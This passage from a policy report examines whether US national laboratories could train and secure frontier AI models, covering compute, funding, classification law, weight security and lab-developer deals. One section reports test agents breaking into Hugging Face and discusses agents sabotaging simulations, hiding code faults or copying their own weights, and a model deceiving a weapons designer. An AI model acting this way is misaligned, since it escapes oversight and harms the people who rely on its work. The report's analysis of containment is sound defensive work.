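45,000 × (0.98×10^15) × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.3×10^26 operations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that xAI used about 5×10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The last column of the table below shows how long each machine would need to perform that many operations.

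| Machine | 16-bit peak of the whole machine | Compute in 100 days at 35% | Time to reach 5×10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 10 exaflops | 3.0×10^25 | 4.5 years |
| Frontier | 15 exaflops | 4.4×10^25 | 3 years |
| El Capitan | 44 exaflops | 1.3×10^26 | 1 year |
| Aurora | 53 exaflops | 1.6×10^26 | 10 months |
| Equinox (planned) | 25 exaflops | 7.6×10^25 | 1.8 years |
| Solstice (planned) | 250 exaflops | 7.6×10^26 | 66 days |

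Training at 8 bits would roughly double the result for El Capitan, Lux and the planned Argonne machines. Aurora probably ranks too high in the table, since El Capitan beat it on the lower-precision test despite a smaller theoretical peak. The assumption of 35% also favours the older machines, because developers have written most of their training software for NVIDIA's and Google's chips, and Aurora uses Intel's.

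Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2×10^25 operations, which El Capitan could perform in just over two weeks. A 100-day run there would pass the 10^26 threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, above which a company would have to submit its model for testing. A laboratory could in principle train a model that large, but the model would still be well behind the frontier.

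No public estimate exists of the compute used to train the closed models released in 2026. They may have used much more than Grok 4 did, since Epoch found that the compute of the largest runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year. If that growth continued, a machine designed to match the largest runs of 2025 would fall far short of those in 2028.

Electricity use gives another rough comparison. In September 2026 Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW, more than thirty times what El Capitan draws. Solstice might need 150 to 200 MW, assuming 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. That would be very large by any laboratory's standards, but about a fifth as much power as Colossus 2 uses.

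### Other people are using the machines

The calculation assumes that one project has a whole machine for 100 days, but the laboratories normally share their computers among many projects. On Frontier or Aurora, scientists from universities, companies and other laboratories compete for a share of the year's computing hours. Their jobs then wait in a queue, and a large job typically runs for a day or less before the next one starts. A training run can save its progress and rejoin the queue, but if it has most of the chips only one day in five, it takes five times as long.

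All of the computing time on Lux is already set aside. The machine offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a group of eight GPUs. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reserves half for the Genesis Mission and half for paying partners and AMD's own development work. A paying partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 400 nodes for 18 days. If DOE gave the Genesis Mission's entire half to one training run for a year, the run would reach about 4.4×10^25 operations, and every other Genesis project on the machine would have to stop. Those projects include designing fusion plants and forecasting river flow for hydroelectric dams, according to TechRadar.

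El Capitan has fewer users, but they would be harder to displace. The three weapons laboratories share it for work on the nuclear stockpile. A 100-day training run would take up more than a quarter of their annual time on it. The President or the Secretary of Energy could give AI priority, but NNSA would then have to delay weapons work.

Pooling the machines would not solve the problem. The Genesis Mission order required DOE to inventory federal computing, and in theory El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together could perform about 3.4×10^26 operations in 100 days, which is less than it took to train Grok 4. They are also in three different states and use three kinds of chip, and one is on a classified network. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange updates to the model, so running one across all three machines would waste much of their capacity.

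A developer also needs computing power for more than the final training run. Researchers first test many designs on smaller models, and some full-sized attempts fail. After the final run, the company needs computing power to refine the model and serve its customers. A government project would not have to serve customers, but it would still need a machine for experiments during the main run.

### What the present machines are enough for

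The other degrees of state frontier AI work need much less computing power. To run a finished model, a laboratory mainly needs enough fast memory to hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up about one terabyte, and a single Lux node has 2.3 terabytes of memory on its GPUs. Los Alamos has already put OpenAI's models on Venado, which has fewer than 3,000 GPUs.

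Testing a model means running it many times, and adapting it to classified data usually takes a small fraction of the compute of the original training, though heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on many tasks, can take much more. Mission, the weapons laboratories' next machine, suits testing and adaptation. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it will run only classified work when it starts in 2027. According to the laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), each of Mission's Rubin GPUs should deliver over 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's. Before Mission starts, Los Alamos is to receive a first instalment called Starlight, two racks with 72 Rubin GPUs each.

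Mission is still too small to train a frontier model. HPE (2025), its builder, describes Mission and Vision as part of a $370 million DOE investment. Argonne's latest plan for a 100,000-chip centre implies a price of at least roughly $60,000 a chip. At $60,000 a chip, $370 million would buy about 6,000 GPUs for the two machines together.

### Who would pay for Solstice?

Of the machines the laboratories have announced, only Solstice approaches the scale of frontier training. Verdict reported that Solstice and Equinox were designed to train and run "large-scale frontier models", although DOE and Argonne present them as machines for science. After the announcement, Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, noted that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice or where it would be located. Its chips may also have changed. Ian Buck of NVIDIA discussed the Argonne machines with Energy Secretary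 Chris Wright at an event in May 2026, and a summary on daily.dev lists 100,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips for Solstice instead of Blackwells. That would raise the estimate above considerably.

In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities to help build a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its grounds. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the center would have computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs, with NVIDIA as an anchor partner. The center matches Solstice in size, site and chip supplier and may be the same project, though neither Smith nor Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) links the two.

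Argonne wants private investors to pay for most of the centre. It estimates that the initial phase alone will need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. It gave companies until 21 August to reply to its request, which is market research and commits nobody to build anything.

The laboratory is looking elsewhere because six billion dollars is nearly three-quarters of what Congress gave all of DOE's science programmes for 2024. AMD (2025) puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at $1 billion. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports another $2.5 billion in computing and technology from the Genesis Mission's partners, but they contributed it to a portfolio of 297 projects.

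Developers and their suppliers work with much larger sums. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI and Nvidia join forces for new enormous Ohio data center* reports that NVIDIA has offered a $105 billion financial guarantee for a single campus in Ohio where OpenAI will be the tenant. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development* cites a New York Times figure that the whole campus could cost $500 billion, about sixty times DOE's annual science budget. Congress could close some of the gap, but it would have to fund the project on a far larger scale than a laboratory computer.

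### Federal land and power

The Ohio campus will stand partly on DOE land. DOE owns large, guarded sites from the nuclear programme, many with high-capacity power lines and few neighbours. Developers are short of places where they can get electricity quickly. In April 2025 DOE asked companies how they might use its land for AI data centres and listed 16 possible sites, several of them at laboratories. That July it chose four to offer first: Idaho, Oak Ridge, Savannah River, and Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. NNSA has since selected Amentum, an engineering contractor, for an AI data centre and energy project at Savannah River.

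The largest project is at Portsmouth, another former enrichment plant, near Piketon in southern Ohio. It is not one of the 17 laboratories. On 20 March 2026 the Department of Energy announced a plan with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*, 2026). SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy would build 10 gigawatts (GW) of new generation, 9.2 GW of it from natural gas, to supply a 10 GW data centre.

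OpenAI became the customer on 17 August. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026) describes a 20-year lease from SB Energy for about 8 GW of computing, on private land and on cleaned-up land that DOE controls. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives the term as ten years. According to the trade site Baxtel, the first 800 MW could open in 2028. That stage would use about 27 times as much power as El Capitan, and the full campus would be more than eight times the size of Colossus 2.

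If construction is finished, DOE land will hold many times the computing power needed to train a frontier model, but DOE will be able to use almost none of it.

### Who would own and control the computers

According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre at Portsmouth, OpenAI will occupy it, and NVIDIA will be the only supplier of AI chips. DOE mainly supplies the land. OpenAI would train its own models there, and owning the land gives DOE no right to use the computers or inspect the model weights on them.

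The government may have more influence over the electricity. Before the lease was signed, Baxtel reported that the US government would own the gas plant, which SB Energy planned to build with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding. The power contracts and the law would determine whether officials could use that ownership to set conditions for OpenAI.

At the other extreme, the government owns El Capitan, Livermore's contractor runs it, and NNSA decides what it is for. DOE could assign it to a frontier AI project without any company's permission. Lux falls in between. Oak Ridge operates it for DOE, but AMD has paid part of the cost and has a claim on part of its computing time, so DOE could not take over the whole machine without breaking or renegotiating its agreements.

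Argonne's proposed centre could be closer to either model. The laboratory has asked possible partners how they would govern it and whether they would pay to reserve capacity. Investors who put in $6 billion will presumably want much of the capacity for themselves or their customers. If DOE wanted the option of a months-long government training run, the contract would have to include that option before construction, and the investors would probably charge for it.

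Portsmouth is on a federal site and is large enough for the kind of secure project that Harris and Harris proposed, but it is designed for a commercial tenant. Converting it later would mean buying out or overriding the lease and perhaps rebuilding parts of the campus, since some protections are hard to add once the machines are installed.

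## Can the laboratories protect model weights and run models on classified data?

The weapons laboratories can run a commercial model on classified data, and Los Alamos already does. Protecting a frontier model's weights from a determined foreign state is harder. The laboratories have vetted staff, armed guards and closed networks that developers lack, but no public evidence shows that any US facility meets the standard security specialists have proposed for the most valuable models.

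### Layers of protection at a weapons laboratory

To read a weapons file at Los Alamos, a person must have a clearance and a work-related need to know its contents, and must enter a "limited area", a part of the site where guards or badge readers check everyone who comes in. Personal phones are not allowed inside, visitors without a clearance need an escort, and the most sensitive material is kept in alarmed vaults.

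The file is on a classified network with no connection to the internet. Encrypted lines link the classified networks of NNSA sites, so an isolated network can still span several states. Staff must log and lock away disks and other removable media that hold classified data, and many classified workstations have no drive or port for such media.

Counterintelligence officers at the laboratories review foreign visitors, brief staff before they travel abroad and look into suspicious approaches. The laboratories' security measures make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, a clearance cannot stop a trusted employee from copying a file, but a workstation without a USB port makes copying harder.

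The full set of protections applies only to classified work. Solstice, the laboratories' largest planned AI computer, would be at Argonne, which admits outside and foreign researchers and does not have the laboratories' tightest security.

### Could the Atomic Energy Act make model weights secret?

DOE also has a legal power that no AI company has. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is classified automatically, which lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the doctrine could apply to AI models, and in some cases to the weights themselves.

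They rely mainly on the 1979 case *United States v. Progressive*. A journalist, Howard Morland, had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish his article. The government sued, arguing that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. A model that pieces together a weapon design from public physics would do much the same thing Morland did.

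Zhang and Henderson treat the weights of open and closed models differently. If a developer publishes the weights and anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights, or at least the relevant part, may have been secret from the moment training encoded the information. If the developer keeps the weights and filters the model's answers, perhaps only the forbidden outputs would count as secret. On their reading, the Secretary of Energy could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a release.

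DOE has already applied the Act to private technology. In 2001 it classified parts of SILEX, a privately developed laser process for enriching uranium. But the Act clearly covers uranium enrichment, whereas very few of a frontier model's capabilities relate to nuclear weapons. The Act would give DOE no authority over a model that is dangerous because it can write computer viruses or deceive its operators.

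The 1979 ruling is also a weak precedent. It was a preliminary order from a trial court, and the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no appeals court decided the question. Criminal penalties under the Act require an intent to harm the United States or reason to believe that harm will follow. Zhang and Henderson think that developers' public warnings about nuclear risk could help prosecutors show that the developers had reason to expect harm.

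Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think that classifying AI research would be a classic "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts seldom allow. They also conclude that an agency's authority over AI research has to come from Congress, and they present the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

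DOE cannot expand the Restricted Data category at will. FAS's *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* reported that DOE needed legislation in 2012 to move some nuclear information, including information about foreign atomic programmes, back into the category. The U.S. Code now permits this only when it serves national security and Restricted Data is the more suitable form of protection.

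Whether the Act applies therefore depends heavily on the model. A copy that a laboratory has retrained on Restricted Data would almost certainly be secret, because users might extract the data from it. The Act could plausibly cover published weights that yield a workable bomb design. It gives officials a poor basis for seizing an ordinary commercial model just because they consider it too powerful.

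### Bringing a commercial model into the NNSA cloud

On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. It was the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data, which approves it for use across NNSA rather than at one site. The cloud connects weapons laboratories with the plants that make weapons parts. NNSA plans to use it for engineering design, simulation, data analysis and its first Genesis Mission work.

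NNSA already had some classified cloud services. Sandia Lab News (2025) reported that a Sandia team had put Microsoft's Azure Secret cloud and Office 365 on the national security network, mainly to help people at different sites work together. Five months before the AWS announcement, ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA explores pilot project with AWS for Genesis, fed spending site says* (2026) reported a contract called "AWS Genesis Demonstrator" for high-performance computing and data processing. NNSA awarded it without competition, for at least $10 million and up to $30.7 million.

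That is small compared with what developers spend. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026) that the agency was for decades the world's most important customer for supercomputers, but that with AI "the U.S. government can no longer set the pace". He argued that a purchase taking five to seven years would be obsolete on delivery, and that commercial clouds let the agency keep up with industry.

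NNSA's announcement does not explain how a developer's model would enter the cloud. On classified networks generally, staff copy the weights onto an encrypted drive or send them through a one-way link, then check that the file that arrives matches the one the developer supplied. They can scan the accompanying software for known malware, but nobody can read through a trillion weights to see whether someone has trained a hidden behaviour into the model.

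An official then has to authorise the system, which means accepting in writing the risk of running it with a particular kind of data. AWS designed its Secret Cloud to meet the Defense Department's security requirements, and it has a programme that helps other companies get commercial software into its Secret and Top Secret clouds. A system that handles Restricted Data also needs DOE's approval. NNSA has approved the cloud as a whole, but a new model running in it would normally need its own review.

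The model also needs chips inside the classified system. A laboratory cannot use spare capacity in the public cloud when demand rises, because secret prompts would leave the closed network. Amazon advertises access to its own AI chips and to frontier models for scientists across the national laboratories, but the advertisement does not specify which of them run on Restricted Data. A laboratory can instead use its own machine, as Los Alamos did with Venado.

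Models on classified networks are hard to keep up to date. Developers replace their models every few months and can correct a fault in an online service within hours, but each new version for a classified network has to go through the transfer and checks again. Scientists there may therefore be using an older model, and if someone finds a way around its safeguards, the classified copy may stay vulnerable after the developer has fixed the public one.

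Running a model on a classified network also restricts who can read its logs. A developer normally records what users ask and how its model responds, and searches those records for misuse and malfunctions. On a classified network the records may contain Restricted Data, so they have to stay there and only cleared people can read them. The developer's uncleared staff cannot see prompts, answers or most error reports. If the model deceives a weapons designer, the people who know most about its training may receive only a brief unclassified summary.

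A developer can get security clearances for some of its employees, who can then investigate inside the classified environment. They still cannot share a classified transcript with uncleared colleagues or use it to train the next public model.

### Past failures and DOE's replies

The best-known security case at a laboratory involved an authorized employee. Between 1993 and 1997, Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos, moved files used to simulate nuclear weapons from the classified system to an unclassified one and copied many of them onto portable tapes. Los Alamos dismissed him in March 1999 during an investigation into suspected Chinese spying, and prosecutors charged him with 59 offences that December.

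The case against Lee largely collapsed. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, and in September 2000 pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information. The judge apologised for the government's treatment of him. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but investigators never recovered several of the tapes, which Lee said he had destroyed. A single employee had moved about 800 megabytes of weapons data out of the classified system without anyone stopping him. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up over a thousand times as much space but would fit on one modern portable drive.

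In May 2000, staff at Los Alamos found that two hard drives had disappeared from a vault, where an emergency team kept them for use against nuclear devices that terrorists might build or steal. The laboratory took about three weeks to tell DOE. The drives turned up in June behind a photocopier, in an area that investigators had already searched, and nobody publicly established how they got there.

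Los Alamos then reported two classified disks missing in July 2004 and halted most of its work. Investigators concluded the following January that the disks had never existed and that staff had entered labels in the inventory without creating the disks. In October 2006, police on a drug raid found classified documents and USB drives at the home of a former subcontractor employee who had scanned files at the laboratory. DOE proposed a $3 million fine against the University of California, which had run the site until that June.

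Other sites had similar lapses. In *DoE IG Reveals Laptop Lapses At Y-12 Plant*, Lobsenz reported that people had repeatedly taken unauthorised laptops into a restricted area of a uranium plant in Tennessee. The operator failed to report the problem promptly. DOE's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found no loss of classified information. In another case from the 2000s, Lobsenz reported that counterintelligence officers were concerned that foreign researchers with laptops could get into an NNSA laboratory's internal network.

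In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, to break into many organisations, including NNSA. Microsoft identified Chinese state-backed groups among the attackers. DOE said that the attack had affected "a very small number of systems", that its wide use of Microsoft's cloud had limited the damage, and that it was restoring the affected systems. Journalists at the time reported no known loss of classified information. The break-in shows the risk of keeping model weights on an ordinary network, though it doesn't show that hackers could have reached weights on an isolated one.

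Auditors have found persistent weaknesses in those ordinary networks. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted six basic cybersecurity practices and that they supervised their subcontractors' security unevenly. This supervision matters more at the laboratories than at most agencies because contractors run the laboratories and hire subcontractors.

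In *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), published in August 2025, the DOE Office of Inspector General acknowledged that DOE, including NNSA, had corrected some earlier weaknesses. ExchangeMonitor reports that, across 29 locations, sites had closed 19 of 63 recommendations from 2024. That December the DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) named intellectual property theft, cybersecurity and AI among the department's main challenges. According to MeriTalk, the office warned that DOE had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity.

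The next review, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), lists 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years, and 73 recommendations. Access controls were weak partly because managers had not spotted the risk of people having access they didn't need. Managers at two locations rejected nine of the recommendations, but the inspector general stood by the test results and kept those recommendations open.

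DOE was more receptive to an audit by the accounting firm KPMG in May. It accepted all 11 recommendations and promised corrective action. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) summarises the problems, which included outdated contract terms and an incomplete inventory of DOE's information systems. Anyone guarding weights needs a complete inventory, because an attacker could steal a forgotten copy from a badly protected server even if the main copy is secure.

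None of these recent reviews shows that the classified networks have the same faults. The inspector general's yearly reviews cover unclassified systems, and their public versions don't identify the sites that did badly. The recent reviews do show that DOE can take years to get its contractors to fix known problems.

### Measuring the laboratories against RAND's security levels

RAND (2024), by researchers at the policy institute RAND and a security company, sets out five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights. To claim a level, an organisation must also meet the requirements of every level below it.

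No public audit has scored a laboratory on this scale, so the last column below is a rough judgement based on the laboratories' usual security rules and the auditors' reports.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the requirements | How a weapons laboratory compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logs, software updates | Classified networks should meet it; access controls on unclassified networks have recurring faults |
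| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Guarded data centres, outside reviews, tracking of devices and copies of weights | Strong on guards and reviews; DOE's inventory of systems is incomplete |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very limited access to weights, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme | Strong on vetting; needs special software for weights |
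| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data leaving, encryption during use, no personal devices, four independent layers of security | Strong on isolation and device bans; no public evidence on the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | No public evidence that any laboratory meets it |

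SL5 also requires the same protection as Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category for closely held intelligence. NNSA's authorisation of its AWS cloud for Secret/Restricted Data would therefore not satisfy SL5 on its own. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a more detailed version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in "enclaves", small protected zones inside an already isolated network, where only approved code can run. The buildings would follow the government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding to block radio signals that leak from equipment.

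A physical limit on the data leaving an enclave would protect the weights even if other defences failed. The protection comes from the sheer size of a frontier model:

time to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

At a million bytes a second, a thief could steal one terabyte (10^12 bytes) in about 12 days. At 10,000 bytes a second, the theft would take more than three years, but the model could still send out well over a thousand words of text every second. A thief who accepted a less precise copy could finish sooner. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

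The laboratories' clearest advantage is in vetting personnel. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough for SL5 and suggest that developers may need government help. DOE already has the investigators, clearances and legal powers to do this. The laboratories have much less of an advantage in hardware, because they buy the same chips as everyone else. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, some protection of data in memory depends on a separate processor, and the security design does not cover attackers with physical access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for research into hardware that protects the weights directly, partly for national security sites where existing protected chips are inadequate.

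Developers appear to be further behind. In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most had about finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with the best perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Harris and Harris report that insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This does not disprove the insiders' account, since victims may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it, but the claim rests on anonymous testimony.

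In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposed a way for the government to reach SL5. He wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He suggested that the Pentagon or DOE start with small secure sites that run finished models without training new ones. In an emergency, these sites could also take in a model whose developer discovered after training that it was too dangerous to leave where it was. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and private operators would run them, an arrangement based on the national laboratories.

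This sequence suits what the laboratories do well. Holding a finished model requires protecting one large file and the machines that run it. Training a new model also requires protecting the methods behind it, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes as much harder to contain. These methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some can leak in a short conversation.

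### Keeping an agent inside

Guards and closed networks mainly keep people out, but laboratories also face the problem of keeping AI agents in. These agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

If the test had run on a network with no link to the internet, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face that way. Physical separation is more dependable than a software filter because a mistake in the settings can open the filter. Separation also makes it much harder for an agent to copy its own weights to a computer elsewhere.

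Isolating a network, even well, doesn't stop an AI agent from misusing what is inside it. On NNSA's cloud, that could include weapons designs and tools shared by several sites, depending on the agent's permissions. An agent could alter a simulation so that its results were slightly wrong, or hide faults in code that engineers rely on. Isolated networks also take in software updates and data, and people carry disks between machines. The Stuxnet virus reached isolated computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably on USB drives.

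Clearances offer little help with models, which have no personal history or finances to investigate. Need-to-know is also difficult to apply. If Los Alamos retrained a model on files from several restricted programmes, the model might reveal one programme's secrets to someone cleared only for another. The laboratory could train a separate copy for each programme or let the model look up only the files that a particular user may see, but either approach would lose some of the benefit of combining the data.

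Thiergart and colleagues class a model that tries to sabotage research or steal its own weights as an insider threat. They expect many defences against foreign spies to work against it too, but their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. DOE's testing has concentrated on attacks from outside. Darío Gil, the director of the Genesis Mission, said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that his teams simulate AI-driven attacks on their systems and use AI to defend them. To contain an agent already inside, a laboratory would also have to limit what the agent can change, record its actions where it cannot edit the record, and employ staff with security clearances who can recognise when it is misbehaving.

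## What have the laboratories and frontier AI developers done together since 2025?

Since January 2025, the laboratories have mostly gained access to developers' finished models. The closest arrangement to government custody of those models is at Los Alamos, which runs OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer. No public agreement provides for a laboratory to train a frontier model, and the partners have not measured most of what they have announced.

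DOE and the companies have published press releases about these arrangements but not the contracts, so the table's entries on binding force and control are partly inferences.

| Date | Arrangement | What changed hands | Binding? | Who controls the model | Degree of state frontier AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2025 | OpenAI's models on Venado | Installed models, advice from cleared OpenAI staff | Signed agreement, terms unpublished | Los Alamos holds the copy; OpenAI's rights over it are unpublished | Use, with physical custody |
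| February 2025 | Trial day at nine laboratories | A day's access to models, scientists' feedback | One-off event | Developers | Use |
| July 2025 | Claude for all Livermore staff | Licences for about 10,000 people | Yes, as a commercial licence | Anthropic | Use |
| December 2025 | Memoranda with 24 organisations | Information and plans | Generally not | Developers | None until further agreements follow |
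| December 2025 | Google DeepMind's access programme | Access to scientific AI tools | Terms unpublished | Google | Use |
| July and October 2026 | Company pledges to the Genesis Mission | Computing credits, model access, some money | Only once written into contracts | Developers | Use |

### OpenAI's models on Venado

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on Venado, to be shared by researchers from all three weapons laboratories. o1 was OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network, where the models could help with national security research.

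The installation took seven months. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running o3, a later model in the same series. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April and its successor, GPT-5, three weeks before the announcement, so the weapons laboratories were one model generation behind ChatGPT users.

Because Venado is on a classified network, the laboratory must hold a copy of the weights that OpenAI cannot switch off or update over the internet. This gives the government physical control of the model, but it has full custody only if OpenAI also has no right to withdraw or change the model, which is unclear from the public statements. Those statements also contain no reference to retraining the model on Restricted Data, so there is no public evidence that the project has reached the degree of adaptation.

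OpenAI has kept some influence over how the laboratories use its models. For nuclear security work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and AI safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say whether it could veto a use. The review would depend on what the laboratories told OpenAI and on the few employees cleared to see the work.

The planned uses include studying how plutonium ages, which affects how long existing warheads remain reliable, and checking safeguards against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then the acting head of NNSA, also mentioned analysing diagnostic data, designing better experiments and running facilities better. These uses are research support, and neither Robbins nor Los Alamos described the model as designing weapons.

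### From a day of trials to a laboratory-wide licence

On 28 February 2025, OpenAI hosted the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" with nine national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke there of a new Manhattan Project. According to the Department of Energy, the scientists tried out the models, judged their answers and helped to improve future systems.

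In return for a day's free access, the developers got feedback from more than a thousand specialists. Without such experts, a company would struggle to spot a model's mistakes in fusion physics or materials chemistry. DOE did not state in its announcement who owns the feedback or whether developers may train on it.

Anthropic also counts the session among its earlier work with the laboratories. In March 2025, about 3,200 Livermore scientists and operational staff tried its model Claude at a separate event. By July the laboratory was extending Claude to its entire workforce of about 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*.

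Livermore's version of Claude can take in hundreds of documents or more than 100,000 lines of code in a single request, and it logs how staff use it. Anthropic lists fusion energy, 3D printing, biological threats and tracking radioactive releases as areas of work. The company mentions teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects" but does not claim that Claude runs on Livermore's classified network.

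The licence covers far more people than the Venado agreement but gives the government much less control. Livermore's staff use the research assistant as an online service, and Anthropic decides when to update or retire the model behind it. Anthropic had also worked with NNSA on nuclear-risk testing, separately from this licence.

### The December 2025 memoranda

On 18 December 2025, DOE announced that 24 organisations had signed memoranda of understanding for the Genesis Mission. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and NVIDIA, along with cloud companies, chip designers and start-ups. Each signatory had answered a DOE request for information or already had a project with the department or the laboratories.

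The signatories were at different stages of working with DOE. Amazon Web Services was already developing AI tools with the Idaho laboratory. Radical AI, a New York company that builds automated materials laboratories, had no active DOE project but negotiated changes to its memorandum to fit its speciality, FedScoop reported. A signature therefore shows interest in working together, but the work may not have started.

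Anthropic called its arrangement a multi-year partnership covering energy, biology and scientific productivity, but was more cautious about what DOE would receive. It "seeks to provide" researchers with Claude and a team of engineers, who would build AI agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments, and "aspires to expand" its existing arrangements. Two weeks later, in *The Genesis Mission* on the trade site ExecutiveGov, Jamison (2026) described these aims as already under way, writing that Anthropic "provides AI tools and technical expertise" as part of the collaboration.

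Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, promised scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to its scientific models and agents. The first was AI co-scientist, a system that proposes and compares research hypotheses. Google's statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*, said the system would be available that day. It runs on Google's cloud, so the laboratories would use it without holding the model's weights.

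Much less is known about xAI. DOE listed the company among the signatories but did not say what it would supply. The listing does not show that laboratory scientists are using Grok, xAI's model, or that xAI has provided DOE with model weights or engineers.

### What did the companies pledge in 2026?

DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 as a single point of contact for partners. Its working groups cover areas such as checking models and sharing data. By July its members included all 17 laboratories, five other NNSA sites and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies.

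Three large sums have since appeared in announcements about the mission, and they measure different things:

- DOE's own figure for partners' contributions is "more than $800 million". The Department of Energy (2026) published it on 22 July and included computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding.
- The White House announced $2.4 billion from 11 companies on 8 October. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* describes these pledges as AI tools and computing resources for more than 15 federal agencies.
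- The "more than $5 billion" in White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) is federal money, also spread over more than 15 agencies.

The $2.4 billion may include the earlier $800 million, so adding them could count some pledges twice. The $2.5 billion that MeriTalk reported as the partners' contribution probably covers much the same pledges.

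Chip companies pledged most of the October total, with $1 billion from NVIDIA and $500 million from AMD. The three frontier developers on the list pledged $500 million together, with $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. Microsoft and xAI had signed memoranda in December but were not among the 11.

The October pledges are credits and tools, not cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* points out that the White House did not say over what period the pledges would be delivered, how they would be split between agencies or how their values were calculated. A developer sets the price of its own service, so if OpenAI values its credits at the price it charges customers, $200 million of credits could cost the company much less than that to provide.

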